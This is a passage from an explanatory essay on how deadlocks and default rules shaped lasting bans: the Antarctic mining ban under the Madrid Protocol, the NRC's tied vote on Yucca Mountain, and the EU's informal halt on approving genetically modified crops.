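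That history makes sense if the members disagree over values. A government that thinks people shouldn't kill whales at all has no reason to change its vote when a population recovers. But a government that accepted the ban as a pause for research may conclude that no amount of research will end it, and so prefer leaving to producing evidence.

### Mining in Antarctica

Governments came close to allowing mines in Antarctica before they banned them. In 1988, after six years of talks, they adopted a convention on mineral resources. Nobody could have explored an area in detail or mined it until the members unanimously agreed to open it, so a deadlock would have kept it closed. But companies could have prospected without permission, and the convention set out the steps by which a mine could eventually go ahead.

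In 1989 Australia refused to sign the Antarctic minerals convention, and France joined it in opposition. Both claim territory in Antarctica, and the convention couldn't take effect without the countries that do. Two accidents that year had strengthened the environmental case against it. The Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March. Some Australian ministers also worried about losing control over minerals in Australia's claimed territory. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, Australia and France then pushed for a treaty to protect the whole Antarctic environment.

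Their refusal was risky because governments had agreed in 1977 to hold off from mining only while they negotiated rules for it. If the convention had failed and nothing had replaced it, a country could have argued that the restraint no longer applied. Instead, governments adopted the Madrid Protocol in October 1991. Article 7 of the protocol prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research" (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991).

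The United States had resisted a ban that nobody could lift, so the negotiators wrote a detailed procedure for changing it. The important votes belong to the *consultative parties*, which are the governments that take part in decisions under the Antarctic Treaty, mostly because they do substantial research there. They can change the protocol at any time if they all agree.

A second route opens in January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect. It has these steps:

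1. Any consultative party can call a review conference.
2. To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of all the protocol's members. That majority must include three quarters of the 26 governments that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
3. To bring the amendment into force, three quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it. All 26 of the 1991 governments must be among them.
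4. An amendment that lifts the mining ban must also contain binding rules for deciding whether a mine is acceptable and on what conditions.

The third step gives each of the 26 a veto. The fourth prevents another gap like the one that opened in 1989, because governments can't lift the ban until they agree on rules for mining, and the ban continues if they deadlock.

The compromise with the United States limited the veto. If an amendment that lifts the ban hasn't taken effect within three years of its adoption, any member can then give two years' notice and leave the protocol. Suppose that 20 of the original 26 vote for mining in 2048 and six refuse to ratify. The six can keep the ban in force for everyone who stays, but the others could leave in 2053. A government that wants to mine would still need broad support at the conference before it could leave this way.

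*The Antarctic Treaty*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, explains that neither the treaty nor the protocol has an end date, though people often believe that the mining ban expires in 2048. The consultative parties have tried to correct this mistake. All 29 reaffirmed the ban in 2016, partly in response to inaccurate news reports, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). They did so again in Helsinki in 2023, in a resolution that the Daily Maverick (2024) discusses.

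The protocol's most obvious weakness is its exception for scientific research. In January 2023, campaigners in Cape Town protested against the arrival of the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that surveys the rock beneath the Southern Ocean. Its critics regard the surveys as a search for oil and gas. Such surveys can prepare for mining, but they don't extract anything, and a country that wanted to drill would still have to break the protocol openly or leave it.

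Nobody has mined Antarctica so far, and little has been lost by waiting, because the minerals remain in the ground and later generations can still decide to mine them. But the ban hasn't been seriously tested. Thick ice, distance and bad weather would make most Antarctic minerals very expensive to extract, so companies have had little reason to press for them. A discovery that made mining profitable would show how much of the restraint came from the treaty.

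### A tie over nuclear waste

The United States has no permanent place for the used fuel from its nuclear power plants. In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for an underground repository, and in 2008 the Department of Energy applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for permission to build it. Nevada objected throughout. In 2010, under President Obama, the department asked to withdraw its application in a way that would have barred it from applying again.

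A licensing board inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused the withdrawal in June 2010. The board reasoned that the department couldn't drop the application because Congress had told it to seek a licence. The commission then took more than a year to review that ruling. One of the five commissioners recused himself, and the other four split 2–2.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) states that the commissioners were "evenly divided on whether to take the affirmative action" of overturning or upholding the board. Justice Field had also used the phrase "affirmative action" in *Durant* to explain why a tied court leaves the earlier judgment in place. By that reasoning, the board's ruling stood and the application was still pending.

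But the second paragraph of the order told the board to wind up its work by the end of the month because of budget limits. A Maine Legislature (2011) report objected that this contradicted the tie, which should have restarted the proceedings. The Associated Press' *NRC allows closure of Yucca Mountain nuclear dump* described the order as a victory for the commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who had worked to close the project. World Nuclear News' *Yucca Mountain put on ice* (2011) noted that the project stopped without an official conclusion on whether the site was safe.

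The tie therefore favoured continuing, but the lack of money mattered more. An agency can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so a deadlock in Congress over funding stops a project whatever the agency's own rule for ties.

South Carolina and Washington State, which were waiting for the government to remove waste from old weapons plants, were among those who went to court. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held the case for a year to give Congress time to act. In August 2013 it ordered the commission to resume work (*In re Aiken County*). The law required the commission to consider the application and decide by a deadline that had already passed. The commission still had about $11.1 million to spend on the review, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. Judge Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that an agency can't ignore a legal duty because it disagrees with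 the policy or expects Congress to withhold money later.

Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented. He thought the order was pointless because the remaining money could not pay for a full review, so the commission would do little more than unpack its files and pack them up again.

Both judges were partly right. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that the commission's staff finished their safety report in January 2015 and concluded that the repository would meet the applicable standards. They also advised against authorising construction until the government had obtained the necessary land and water rights and supplemented its environmental study. The commission completed that supplement in 2016, which used up nearly all the money. The court order therefore led the commission to complete evidence that the tie had left unfinished, but not to reach a decision.

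Congress has provided no new money for the repository since the 2010 budget year, although President Trump asked for it three times in his first term. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows the government to consider for permanent disposal. The plants held about 99,000 metric tons of used fuel in May 2026 and add about 2,200 tons a year. At that rate, nearly a third of that fuel has built up since the 2011 tie.

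An approved repository would not have prevented all of that build-up, because it would have taken years to open and the law caps its first phase at 70,000 tons. But the delay has cost the government $12.2 billion in judgments, because it had promised to start collecting the fuel in 1998 and didn't (Larson 2026, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*). Larson counts 80 storage sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor to bring in revenue.

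Supporters of the repository can fairly say that blocking it left the hazard in place. Opponents can reply that steel and concrete casks keep the fuel safe for decades, and that the government can still move it to a better site. Fuel in a sealed repository would be much harder to move. This is a reasonable argument for waiting if people use the time to find the better site. But casks need guards and maintenance, and some of the waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. As with the smallpox stocks, it is easy to keep delaying because one more year never looks very dangerous.

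The block also applied only to disposal, so power plants could keep producing waste without a new vote on where to put it. If Congress had made each plant's licence depend on progress with a repository, the plants' owners and customers would have had a strong reason to help break the deadlock. But if they had failed, the country might have lost a low-carbon source of electricity.

Attempts to find another site have met the same resistance. The commission licensed two private storage sites, in Texas in 2021 and New Mexico in 2023, but both states objected and the developers have reportedly given up. In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states to volunteer instead. Twenty-six applied to host new nuclear campuses that could include waste storage or disposal, and in July the department named Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists.

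### Europe's unofficial halt on modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although it had no law against doing so. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain.

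Ministers voted with weighted votes at the time, and approving a crop took 62 of 87. Any group with 26 votes could therefore prevent approval, which made it a *blocking minority*. The five governments had 30 between them:

| Government | Votes |
|---|---|
| France | 10 |
| Italy | 10 |
| Greece | 5 |
| Denmark | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 2 |

If ministers didn't act within three months, the European Commission was supposed to adopt its own draft approval, so a blocking minority should not have been enough to keep a crop off the market. But the Commission didn't want to override the five governments, so it stopped sending drafts forward, while national officials held up other applications with repeated questions. Officials made sure that the final vote never took place because the rules favoured approval after a deadlock.

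The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grow large amounts of modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO rules require governments to complete approval procedures for such products "without undue delay". In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay through a general halt on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

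The EU had argued that the science was changing and that it needed time to write better rules. The panel accepted that a careful review can take a long time, but it did not accept uncertainty as a reason for giving no answer. A government that lacks evidence can still refuse a product, approve it with conditions or restrict it temporarily while it looks for more evidence. The panel also ruled against bans that six member countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because no proper risk assessment supported the bans. It didn't decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could refuse them.

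This means that a country may adopt a rule that silence is not consent, as the Cartagena Protocol does, but WTO members can't delay a decision indefinitely as a precaution. If the mosquito board were deciding on a foreign company's product, leaving the application open after a 4–4 vote could lead to a similar complaint. The outcome would be easier to defend legally if the board's rules treated a tie as a refusal and the board published reasons supported by a risk assessment.

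The halt was only partly cautious. It kept new crops out of European fields, and the EU could reverse it at any time, as it did in May 2004 by approving a type of sweetcorn for import. It also gave the five governments the leverage to get the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for, which took effect in April 2004. But crops approved before the halt stayed on the market. Spanish farmers kept growing modified maize, and European livestock kept eating imported modified soya, for several years before the stricter rules applied to either. Under the halt, new products counted as risky because they were new, without being compared with those already in use.

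### Why some bans last

A default is harder to challenge if the rules state it openly. Courts or trade judges intervened in the two cases where officials had departed from the written rules. American law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on Yucca Mountain, and European law required the European Commission to act when ministers couldn't, so the people who wanted a decision had a legal claim. Whaling countries had no such claim when they lost votes in the International Whaling Commission (IWC), because its Schedule set the catch limits at zero.

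The two formal bans can also be reviewed, but they don't expire if the members can't agree on what should follow, unlike the krill rule that lapsed in 2024. The whaling decision called for a review by 1990, and the Madrid Protocol allows one from 2048.

However, a review has to offer some real chance of change. The Madrid Protocol specifies exactly how many votes a government that wants to mine needs and what the new rules must contain. The IWC has an equally clear voting threshold, but it has never agreed what evidence would justify lifting the ban, and its members have had a working quota formula for more than thirty years without using it. Japan tried to change the ban for decades before it left the IWC.

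The whaling ban was also much easier to escape than the Antarctic mining ban would be. The Madrid Protocol doesn't allow reservations, so no country can join while exempting itself from the mining ban, as Iceland did with whaling. But a treaty with no way out may attract fewer members. Norway and Japan might never have stayed in the IWC after 1982 without the right to object, and the Madrid Protocol had to allow withdrawal in the distant future to satisfy the United States.

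Whether these rules last also depends on demand. Few people now eat whale meat, and nobody has found an Antarctic deposit worth mining. The same rules might be much harder to maintain for a technology that was cheap and very profitable, or one that could save lives. A refusal by the mosquito board would be as easy to reverse as the Antarctic ban. But like the blocked repository, it would leave a hazard in place, so the board would need another plan for reducing malaria.
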